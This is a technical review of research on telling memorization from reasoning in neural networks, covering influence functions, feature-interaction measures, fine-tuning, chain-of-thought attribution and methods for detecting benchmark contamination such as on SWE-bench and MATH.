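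Even for memorized text, the influence of a single document can be tiny. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a document would raise the logarithm of the answer's probability by 1. The most influential document had an influence of 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*. For a question about AI design that the assistant answered in its own words, the highest influence was 0.126. The novel's first sentence is short and widely quoted, so the model probably already gave it a probability close to 1, and another copy would make little difference. Repeated photographs cause the same problem for the memorization score.

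*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared how training documents influence a model's answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones. The study ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, and solving linear equations.

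| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer there | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The answers to many arithmetic steps occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them were not among the most influential. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. There was no such overlap for most factual questions. This is good evidence that the models learned a procedure for finding slopes from documents that explain or apply it.

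The factual results are harder to interpret as recall, because Ruis and colleagues chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong. They also searched only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered for the mathematical answers. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant.

Individual documents usually had more influence on factual answers than on reasoning answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top documents held a greater share of the total positive influence for mathematical questions. This is the reverse of what one might expect if recalling facts depends on a few documents and reasoning draws on many. Suppose four documents contribute 10, 8, 6 and 6 to a fact, and 3, 1, 1 and 1 to a calculation. Each contributes more to the fact, but the top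 document provides a third of the total for the fact and half for the calculation.

Ruis and colleagues say that this result may be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated question was unrelated to that question. They also suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in the training data before a model can recall it. If so, influence on the recall of memorized facts would be spread across many documents, and the concentration of influence would be a poor label for memorization.

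### How reliable the estimates are

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the definition of influence functions, because a change in a model's weights does not necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

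More recently, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained on all the data had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

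On average, the removed sentences had more influence than the others, but the results for the ten highest-ranked sentences varied widely. With the best method, up to 86% of them contained the right pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. A standard keyword search found the right sentences for reflexive pronouns every time, but it did worse than influence functions on facts.

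In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. Some of these may have helped the model guess, and others may have ranked highly for technical reasons, such as the extra weight the method gave to very short texts like "Buenos Aires, October 23." A low share of sentences that state the fact is therefore only partly a failure of the method.

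Retraining also showed that it is hard to tell where a model learned a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences they found that mentioned both things in a fact, and many that mentioned only one. Their Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its training data, and the retrained model lost only 261 of these. It may have inferred the others from related facts, or the filter may have missed some sentences. So a correct answer to a factual question doesn't show that the model depended on the sentences that state the fact.

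These models were small, and the researchers trained only one for each setting. Larger tests take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns and found that removing influential sentences, even ones without the pattern, reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards and then away from its own answer, and measure which training texts it then predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports a desired claim about the data, so researchers who use influence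 to label memorization should choose their method in advance.

### Interactions between training examples

Measuring the effect of one training example at a time misses joint effects. Butler and colleagues looked for these with ProxySPEX, treating CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as the features. Masking an image means training without it, and the output is a test image's correct-class score minus its highest wrong-class score.

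Suppose this output is −1 without two nearly identical frog photographs, +1 with either one and +1 with both. The AND interaction of the two photographs is 1 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = −2. A negative interaction here means that the photographs are redundant, because each can replace the other. Removing just one would have no effect, so the interaction reveals a dependence that the memorization score misses. If the output rises to +1 only when both photographs are present, the interaction is +2, which Butler and colleagues call synergy. (This is a joint effect on the output, unlike the synergy among neurons in the previous section.)

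Butler and colleagues analyzed 60 test images using results from an earlier study that trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images. The most strongly redundant pairs of training images tended to look like the test image. Synergistic pairs often seemed to provide complementary information, sometimes from different classes. The researchers show these pairs as pictures and acknowledge that their method of selecting synergistic pairs is imperfect. For one test image of a frog, the method selected two redundant images of birds.

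With about 1.25 billion possible pairs, some will also look important by chance. The same networks could still help researchers study repeated examples. If a photograph occurs five times, about one in 32 networks, or roughly 9,400, were trained without any of the copies. Researchers could compare these with the other networks to see whether the right answer depends on training on at least one copy.

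The order of an interaction between training images is unrelated to the order of an interaction between input features. For example, a network might need every patch of a photograph to recognize it but have learned the photograph's label from a single training image. That would be a high-order interaction between patches and a first-order effect of the training image.

### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

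Researchers could connect the two lines of work by measuring the interaction spectrum for each answer and comparing it with how strongly the answer depends on a few training examples. No published study seems to have done this.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces predictions to particular regions of training images. If a training photograph shows a person and a dog, for instance, the person has more influence on the prediction for a test image labelled "person", and the dog has more influence for one labelled "dog". But the method scores each pixel separately and does not measure interactions.

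One of their examples shows why the two measures might disagree. A model learns to add two numbers, but the second number is zero in all its training examples except one, so it learns how to use the second number from that example alone. Its predictions for new cases where the first number is zero depend entirely on that example. Yet the model has learned a rule, and all its interactions are of order one.

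*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined a different input-based measure in image generators, which is how sharply the loss curves when a training image changes slightly. This curvature rose along with the frequency of memorized images. The result is encouraging for input-based measures in general, but curvature can come from single features as well as from interactions.

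Earlier examples show that every combination of interaction order and dependence on training data is possible.

| | Depends on one training example | Draws on many training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order interactions | a painter's birth year from a single document | a car recognized by its wheels and windscreen |
| High-order interactions | a mislabelled frog | the parity of ten bits |

Using interaction order to detect memorization would work well if most real answers resembled the frog or car examples, but it would often misclassify answers if many resembled the birth year or parity examples.

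Feldman and Zhang have already published some of the necessary data, their memorization scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Researchers could take 500 correctly labelled images with high scores and 500 with low scores, and measure the interactions among ten patches of each image. This would take about a million runs of an image classifier, which is much less computation than training thousands of networks.

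Researchers could also use Zhang and colleagues' two networks, trained on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet, to test whether the first network's advantage on its own training images is larger for images with high-order interactions. *TRAP* (2026), a study of private information in language models, shows that comparing two such models gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of how much each example's presence in the training data matters. The estimate is too noisy for judging single images, but much of the noise would average out over large groups.

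Two findings give some reason to doubt that high-order interactions closely match memorization. Feldman and Zhang found that different kinds of network memorized largely the same images, whereas *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* found that networks with different starting weights usually had high-order interactions on completely different images. The comparison is imperfect because the memorization scores are averages over thousands of networks, while the interactions were measured in individual ones. But almost every network must memorize an image with a score near 1, so if high-order interactions reflected memorization, almost every network should have them on that image.

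Any such study would also need to separate memorized images from merely unusual ones. An image of an odd-looking chair may produce high-order interactions in every network, including those not trained on it. Researchers could check this by measuring the image's interactions, with the score for "chair" as the output, in networks trained with and without it. Only interactions that are consistently stronger in networks trained with the image would be evidence of memorization.

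## Measurements on large language models

Retraining a large language model without one document is rarely practical, so Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed part of the prompt instead. Their paper, *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, is the most direct attempt so far to separate memorization from reasoning by measuring interactions in language models.

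### A premise and a question

Lou and colleagues split each prompt into a premise and a question. In one example, the premise is "Caren works as a teacher", the question is "Emily is the colleague of Caren. Emily works as a", and the expected next word is "teacher". They took ten words of the question, masked every combination of them, and calculated AND and OR interactions from the log odds of the expected word. They did this for the question alone and for the question with its premise, which they never masked.

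They also wrote nine logically equivalent versions of each prompt. Some add an irrelevant detail, such as that Caren likes singing, while others paraphrase the premise or change a name. They then calculated the interactions from the average output over all ten versions. For each set *S* of question words, this gives three effects:

foundational memorization = *I*(*S*) for the question alone

in-context reasoning = *I*(*S*) for the ten-version average − *I*(*S*) for the question alone

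chaotic memorization = *I*(*S*) for the original prompt − *I*(*S*) for the ten-version average

Suppose the interaction between "colleague" and "works" is 0.4 for the question alone, 1.3 for the average and 1.5 for the original prompt. Then 0.4 counts as foundational memorization, 0.9 as reasoning and 0.2 as chaotic memorization, which depends on wording that shouldn't matter. The three effects always add up to the interaction in the original prompt.

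| Model | Foundational memorization | In-context reasoning | Chaotic memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.51% | 39.12% | 7.37% |
| LLaMA-7B | 49.61% | 42.82% | 7.57% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.95% | 45.24% | 7.81% |

These are shares of the total strength of all three effects. The differences are too small to rank the models, because the test had only ten items and the reasoning shares have standard deviations of 3 to 7 percentage points. The GPT-3.5-Turbo figures are also open to doubt, because the method masks a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Outside users of GPT-3.5-Turbo can't do that, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers masked words in that model.

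Without the premise, the models had interactions of all orders, so even the effects that Lou and colleagues call memorization were not confined to high orders. This is the most important result for the memorization proposal. Adding the premise mainly removed existing interactions, especially high-order ones, and strengthened or reversed a few low-order ones.

In one of their examples, the premise says that Peter is a pianist, and the question says that his apprentice Emily practices with him and "plays the". The pair "Emily" and "plays" raised the score for "piano", and 76% of this effect was foundational memorization. When the researchers replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", a famous violinist, the model answered "violin". The model had evidently learned Bell's instrument from its training data, and a name and a verb were enough to trigger that association.

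### What the premise changes

An effect that appears without the premise doesn't necessarily come from recall. A model given only "7 + 5 =" may calculate the answer, but the definition counts everything it does as memorization. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between memorization and reasoning, since a model also has to learn its reasoning methods from training data. They therefore limit their claim to memorization that doesn't depend on the context, and assume that nobody could answer their questions without the premise. Even if that holds, a model might favour "teacher" because it is a common job.

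The effects that the premise adds need not involve much reasoning either. In seven of the ten items, the premise contains the answer or a form of it, such as "teacher", "Paris" or "cats" for "cat". A model could do well on these by copying a suitable word. Only two items need a calculation, such as working out which day a three-day train journey ends.

The method's way of counting effects also inflates the reasoning share. If an interaction is 2 without the premise and 0 with it, the method records +2 of memorization and −2 of reasoning. A premise that only stopped the question from affecting the model's output would therefore produce a reasoning share of about 50%, higher than that of any of the three models.

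Context can also change recall itself. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) gave three models the openings of 50,000 passages from a public collection of web text used to train language models. They measured the probability of the exact next 32 tokens with the opening alone, with an unrelated document placed before it, and with a related one.

Most passages that a model was likely to reproduce without added text remained likely when another document came first. Some dropped below the researchers' threshold, and a smaller number rose above it. Nearly all the passages that crossed the threshold were already close to it.

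The effect was large for short openings. For Llama-3-8B with 32-token openings, 318 passages passed the threshold in at least one condition. Replacing the unrelated document with a related one reduced the probability of the median passage's continuation by about 71%. With 128-token openings, the reduction was about 4%.

Lou and colleagues' definitions would class such changes as in-context reasoning, even though only the model's likelihood of reciting a passage changed. An added document can also remove a memorized effect without supplying information that helps with the answer. Replacing the premise about Caren with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would be a simple control. If the high-order interactions still disappeared, their disappearance would not be evidence of reasoning.

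The new low-order effects may also arise because the researchers never mask the premise. If a model needs "Caren" and "teacher" from the premise and "colleague" and "Caren" from the question, the effect depends on four words, but its measured order is two because only the words from the question are counted. This undercount cannot happen with the question-only prompt, which has no premise. The procedure therefore makes reasoning look simpler than it is, relative to memorization.

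Averaging may also contribute to the loss of high-order interactions. The version with the premise is averaged over ten prompts, which cancels some of the model's erratic responses to masking, while the version without it uses a single prompt. The low chaotic share suggests that this effect is small overall, but it could be larger at high orders, where erratic responses have the most influence.

A more basic difficulty is that recall and reasoning may not be separate parts that add up to an answer. Du and colleagues found that their small models used the mechanisms for computing correct answers even when they produced memorized wrong ones. They found this both for addition and for questions that combine two relations between people or things. Removing the mechanisms for correct answers from such a model would also damage its memorized answers.

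### Text that models have memorized

A better test would compare a model's interactions on text it is known to have memorized with those on similar new text. No published study seems to have measured interactions across the full range of orders this way. The closest work is on idioms, fixed phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their separate words.

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens et al., 2024) measured interactions between pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and BERT. In BERT, two tokens from the same idiom or other fixed expression interacted more strongly than average at all distances. In GPT-2, this happened mainly when the tokens were further apart and further from the word the model was predicting.

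Stored phrases thus tend to produce joint effects, as the proposal requires. But a study of pairs can't show whether the effect of a five-word idiom depends on all five words. A strong interaction may also reflect ordinary knowledge of the language, because anyone who understands "break a leg" has to treat the words as a unit.

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) found that versions of GPT-2 and BERT had memorized some idioms but not others. The models gave the final word of memorized idioms an average probability above 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for other idioms and for short passages from Wikipedia. Comparing the interactions in memorized idioms with those in other idioms would be more informative than comparing idioms with ordinary text.

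A model that recites a passage exactly may have stored only part of it and filled the gaps with its general knowledge of language. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that only some of the recited tokens depended on the words that triggered the recitation. Others depended on grammar, such as a closing bracket after an opening one. Interactions measured on a memorized passage might therefore reflect recall for one word and a rule of grammar for the next.

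### Interactions that two models share

Another approach is to check whether different models use the same interactions, on the theory that a useful rule should appear in more than one of them. In their paper on symbolic patterns, Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of newer models: Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They used 100 sentences on subjects such as trade and public health, and scored a next word that both models ranked most likely. To decide which interactions were shared, they used the same criteria for strength and sign as in the tests on image networks.

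Sharing was highest at orders one and two. The researchers draw no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten, where they found very few interactions.

Chance alone would produce some of this decline. Ten words have ten single-word effects but 252 five-word interactions. Suppose each model has eight strong effects at each of these orders, with random positions and signs. A strong single-word effect in one model then has a 40% chance of matching a strong effect in the other in both position and sign, while a five-word interaction has a chance of less than 2%. The tests on image networks have the same problem. A fair comparison would subtract the overlap expected by chance at each order.

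Requiring both models to prefer the same next word also selects cases in which they are likely to behave similarly. Sharing means something different here than in the image experiments, where researchers trained the two networks on separate photographs. Language models learn from large collections of public text that overlap heavily. If two models have memorized the Gettysburg Address, both will continue "Four score and seven years" with "ago", probably relying on the same words. The test would count those interactions as shared, even though they come from memorization.

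Using sentences about events after both models were trained would reduce this problem. Researchers could also add invented documents to only one model's training data and check whether the resulting interactions are missing from the other model.

Two models can also share a bad shortcut. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) measured interactions among ten phrases in descriptions of legal cases. Legal experts and volunteers had already marked which phrases were relevant to the verdict. In one case, Andy bites Charlie, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. Two legal models, one trained on English texts and one on Chinese texts, correctly judged that Andy had committed assault or intentional injury. But in both models, the word "death", which described the result of Bob's actions, lowered the score for that verdict. This first-order effect has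 the same sign in both models, so it could count as generalizable under the sharing test.

In the same study, the models used mostly low-order interactions, and more than half of the total strength came from effects that conflicted with the experts' markings. The researchers suggest that the models had memorized links between striking words, such as weapons, and verdicts. They also argue that the use of low-order interactions challenges the view that language models can reason in many steps. This claim is too strong, because a model can combine several simple steps, and the study measured only how ten phrases affected the verdict. The results do show that low-order interactions don't guarantee sound reasoning.

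### Fine-tuning

The overfitting experiments on image networks have a counterpart in language models. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions during supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example answers for a particular task. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 3 with 3 to 8 billion weights on tasks including recognizing emotions and answering legal questions.

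During roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the models lost many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects cancelled out, and kept a small number of mostly low-order ones. Later, many new high-order interactions appeared, which again largely cancelled out, while the gap between training and test loss widened. In most cases, more than half of the interactions that survived fine-tuning, measured by strength, also appeared in a model with a different design, compared with almost none of those that disappeared.

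This extends the association between high-order interactions and overfitting to language models large enough to be useful. But the sorting method may exaggerate the contrast. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold for "strong" at every measurement. If it drops below once and then returns, it counts as newly emerged. Weak, unstable interactions therefore tend to be classed as removed or new, whatever caused them. If high-order interactions are less stable, they will be overrepresented in those two groups.

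The researchers suggest using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. As with the image networks, that would be a judgment about the whole model. They did not test whether the late interactions were concentrated on answers that depended on particular fine-tuning examples. Developers could check this by repeating a fine-tuning run without some examples, which takes far less compute than training a language model from scratch.

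### Models that write out their reasoning

Many current models write out their working before they answer, which makes it unclear what to count as an input feature. Suppose a model receives "What is 7 + 5?", writes "7 + 5 = 12" and then answers "12". If a researcher masks "7" only in the question, the model can still copy "12" from the working, so the question seems to have no effect. If the working also counts as input, the answer may depend on a single word in the last line of the working. Both measurements would find only low-order interactions, whether the model had calculated the sum or remembered it.

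The researcher could instead let the model write new working for every masked version of the question. But the same prompt can lead to different working each time, so each version needs many runs. With ten features and 100 runs per version, one question would require 102,400 complete solutions. SPEX and ProxySPEX reduce the number of masked versions, but each remaining version still needs many runs.

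The comparison of shared interactions included two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. But it doesn't address this problem, because it measured predictions of the next word in ordinary sentences, not the result of written reasoning.

Studies of written reasoning often use whole sentences as units. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured a sentence's importance by replacing it with one that had a different meaning, letting the model continue 100 times and comparing the final answers. The most influential sentences were typically those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. This shows which steps matter, but a plan can matter equally whether the model worked it out or remembered it from a published solution.

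*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a model's chain of thought into units that the researcher chooses and estimates how strongly each unit depends on each earlier one. Each score measures the effect of one unit on a later one, not an interaction between two earlier units. By default, the method removes one unit at a time. It uses linear equations that add up the separate effects of earlier units, with no term for a joint effect when a conclusion needs two of them together.

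*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) looks for memorization more directly. For each token that a model writes, the method takes the 20 most likely candidates and counts how often each occurs in the training data together with parts of the context. If the more frequent candidates also have higher probabilities, the token gets a high memorization score. The method computes separate scores for the immediately preceding words, the model's earlier reasoning and the original prompt.

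This lets researchers look for recall within a single step of the working, where a measurement of the final answer can miss it. But agreement with frequencies in the training data is weak evidence of recall. After "7 + 5 =", the most frequent continuation is probably "12", and a model that adds correctly will also give it the highest probability.

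## Could interactions reveal a model that passes a test by recall?

Contamination lets a model answer from memory questions that it could not otherwise solve, so its score overstates its ability.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is probably the best-documented case. Each task gives the model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the repair. The model passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. The original repairs are public, and many developers train their models on code from these projects. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned other models about the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the bug report and the repair, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 recalled an exact repair from an identifier and a few words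 of the report. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this test.

Scores like these also affect safety decisions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without help is a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Recall would make a model look more autonomous than it is and could lead to unnecessary precautions. On a test of safe behaviour, recall would be more dangerous, because a model could respond correctly to familiar questions and fail on new ones. More recently, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, were broken. It warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

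### What a detector would have to do

On most contaminated tests, a model recalls some answers and solves others, so a tester needs a detector that classifies each answer. The tester also needs to know how often the detector is wrong, which requires trying it on models with known training data. The detector must use little enough compute to run on a whole test, and it must work on long prompts, since a bug report with its code can run to thousands of words. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors also record what access to the model a method assumes and how long before the model's training cutoff the test came out. It concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

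Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose a model answers 1,000 items correctly, 100 of them by recall, and a detector flags 80% of the recalled answers and 10% of the others. It flags 80 + 90 = 170 answers, of which 47% were recalled.

The detector could still help with the test as a whole. Dropping the flagged items leaves 830 correct answers, of which 20 are recalled, so the share of recalled answers falls from 10% to 2.4%. A tester who knows the error rates can also estimate how many answers were recalled. With no recall, the detector would raise about 100 flags, and each recalled answer adds 0.7 of a flag on average. From 170 flags, the tester would therefore estimate (170 − 100)/0.7 = 100 recalled answers. But if the detector wrongly flags 12% of solved answers instead of 10%, it raises 188 flags, and the same calculation gives 126 instead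 of 100.

### New and reworded questions

A test can rule out recall by asking questions that the model cannot have stored. In 2024, GSM1k used new problems written in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, and some models did worse on them than on GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic kept GSM8K's problems but changed the numbers. Accuracy dropped, which *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026) calls a sign of pattern matching.

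Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test with 5,000 competition problems. With about 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none of them, like models that had never seen the test.

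Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also revealed the recall. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A model reciting a solution seems to get it wrong once it strays from the stored text.

These models had at most 344 million weights and could hardly solve such problems except by recitation. Results for more capable models are less clear. *RePro* (2026) rewrote MATH problems and verified the new versions with formal proofs. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 percentage points on the easiest problems, but some other models improved, often because the rewritten problems were clearer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 mechanical ways. Frontier models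 mostly handled these changes, while the accuracy of open-weight models fell by up to 54% on average. The paper attributes the failures to trouble with the altered text, such as unusual tokens, so a drop in score doesn't necessarily mean that a model had memorized anything.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the code as well as the question in programming tasks. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions throughout each project, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it does. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

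| Model | Original | Reworded report only | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the report made almost no difference. The names in the code mattered much more, so a test that changes only the question could miss most of the effect.

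New names might make the code harder to understand. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the changes. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its successes, and a loss of that size here would have been only four or five tasks. Some of the loss may reflect legitimate knowledge. A programmer who has used Django, a popular web framework, for years will find a bug faster when the files have their usual names. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with new ones, but it submitted the same repair.

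Training on reworded test questions causes a different problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for *semantic duplicates*, which pose essentially the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, both of which are programming tests. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

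They then fine-tuned models on duplicates of half the items in a test. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the items without duplicates. Scores on related tests mostly did not rise. Because the gain extended to new items of the same test, the models were not looking up memorized answers, but what they had learned was much narrower than the skill the test is meant to measure. Testing them on new questions in the same format would not reveal that narrowness.

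Logic puzzles are convenient for studying recall because a small change in the text can change the whole solution. In Knights and Knaves, each character always lies or always tells the truth, and changing one statement can reverse who is who. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) summarizes a study in which models fine-tuned on such puzzles memorized them but also became better at unseen ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar mixture with ZebraLogic, in which a model must match people with their houses, pets and so on. Training on half of the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other. (At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles had been in Olmo's training data word for word, a problem the developers have since fixed.) A worse score on altered puzzles can therefore indicate some recall without showing that the model lacks the skill. *ReverseMath* (2026) tries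 to separate recall from skill with pairs of problems that share a context but ask for different quantities.

Judging single answers this way is harder than comparing scores. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 80% of the time without recall. After a correct answer, it still has a 20% chance of failing a reworded version, so a tester who treats any failure as recall would wrongly flag 20% of its correct answers. If the tester instead requires at least three failures on five reworded versions, the rate falls to about 6%, assuming the failures are independent.

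*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) argues that a model that relies on recall will tend to keep its old answer after a small edit changes the question's meaning. There are many ways to be wrong, so giving exactly the old answer is much stronger evidence of recall than an ordinary error. *TEA-Bench-BR* applies the same idea to programming by keeping the name of a well-known clinical instrument but changing its rules. A model that writes code for the original rules is probably relying on memory. A badly made test can also reveal recall by accident. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added in about version 4.1 of the software.

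### Tests for text the model has seen

Other methods try to detect whether the test was in the training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared three statistical methods on 25 models. *LLM Dataset Inference* combines many weak signs that a model was trained on a text, and checks whether they are stronger for the suspect text than for similar text that was not in the training data. *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* generates its own unseen text for this comparison. *CoDeC* puts another item from the same dataset before each item. This usually raises a model's confidence on material it was not trained on, so a drop in confidence suggests that the model was trained on the dataset.

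The three tests were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. In one experiment with 32 cases, half of them involving text the model had seen, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC classed every dataset as seen, so it was right in 16. LLM Dataset Inference needs unseen text that closely resembles the suspect text, and it raised false alarms when the two differed in ways other than whether the model had seen them.

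These results apply to whole datasets. Tests of single examples are noisier, and *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that their signals may become much less informative at the scale of pretraining. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) adds that small changes in wording can change the result.

Programming tasks allow a more direct approach because public projects keep a dated history of their code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether a project was in the training data by prompting the model with pieces of the project's code and seeing whether it produces the rare, hard-to-guess words that come next. It then checks whether the repair for a given task was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, the model has very likely seen the repair.

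On three models with known training data, the method scored a contaminated task higher than a clean one about 90% of the time and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean tasks. It needs only the model's text output, so it also works on closed models. Of all these methods, it comes closest to meeting the requirements above.

When Wu and colleagues removed flagged tasks from two public leaderboards, the success rates of the ten best submissions on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025, which suggests that newer models depend much less on having seen the repairs. But the remaining tasks may also differ from the flagged ones in other ways, such as how recently the bug was fixed.

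The method shows that a model was exposed to a repair, but not that the model needed it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) looked for copying instead and found that successful solutions by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had little text in common with the original ones. That rules out word-for-word recitation, but a model can also remember the idea behind a repair and write different code. (Anthropic, as *SWE Atlas* notes, screens several programming tests for signs of memorization and leaves flagged tasks out of its main scores.)

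Models can also correctly guess details that they seem to remember. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it. Improving a benchmark doesn't rule out memorization either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks and reports that frontier systems now solve almost all the tasks in the new version. But the code fixes behind those tasks are still older than the models, so the models could have memorized them during training.

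### Flat directions in the weights

Merullo and colleagues looked for memorization in the curvature of the loss, which describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. The curvature is high for a single memorized example because changing certain weights quickly makes the answer wrong. But each memorized example depends on different directions in the weights, so those directions look flat when the curvature is averaged over many examples. Directions that many examples share remain curved.

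The researchers split some of the weight matrices of OLMo-2 7B, a language model, into components, ranked the components by average curvature and removed the flattest ones. The model had recited 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, but after the removal it recited 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its performance on other tasks depended strongly on the type of task.

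| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The same edit worked on an image network that had fitted wrong labels for 10% of its training images. After the edit, the network gave the memorized label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. This is stronger evidence than any interaction study has provided, because removing the components removed most of the recall.

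A test for recall that flagged every correct answer the edit makes wrong would fail, as the mathematics results show. It would flag at least a quarter of the model's correct mathematical answers, whether the model had memorized them or calculated them. One problem says that Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model wrote the same working before and after the edit and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but the edited model gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized such sums, or it may calculate them using parts of the weights that few other tasks need.

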